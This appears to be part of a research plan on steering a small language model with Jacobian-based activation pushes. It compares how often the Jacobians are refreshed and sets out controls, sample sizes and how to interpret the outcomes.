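- Jacobians refreshed from the current text every 50 tokens.
- Jacobians refreshed from the current text at every token.
- Jacobians replaced every 50 tokens by ones from an unrelated text.

The last version tests whether the Jacobians need to fit the current text. Qwen2.5-0.5B would be a practical model, because a full refresh takes only 896 products per layer.

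A fair comparison controls for steering strength, computation and text quality. The average push, as a share of the activation's norm, should be the same in all versions, since a fresh Jacobian might otherwise do better only because it pushes harder. The computation saved by the fixed version should be put back into it, for example by averaging Jacobians over more texts or by generating several answers and keeping the best. To control for text quality, the researcher could try a range of setpoints and compare how often the behaviour appears at equal perplexity and accuracy on a general test.

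Each answer should be 1,000 tokens long. At several points in each answer, the researcher would compare the fixed and fresh Jacobians' predictions with the push's actual effect, and a judge not used for steering would score the surrounding text. Repeating the predictions on the same text for both versions would separate the effect of the Jacobians from the effect of the versions having written different words. The test would need about 1,250 answers per version to detect an increase from 70% to 75% in the share of answers with the intended behaviour.

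If the fresh Jacobians predict better but do not make the behaviour more common, drift in the linear model is not limiting steering, and the computation would be more useful for finding a better direction. If the fixed version performs as well as the refreshed one until token 100 and then does worse, a refresh every 50 tokens may be enough. If the version with unrelated Jacobians does as well as the refreshed one, fitting the Jacobians to the current text has no benefit.
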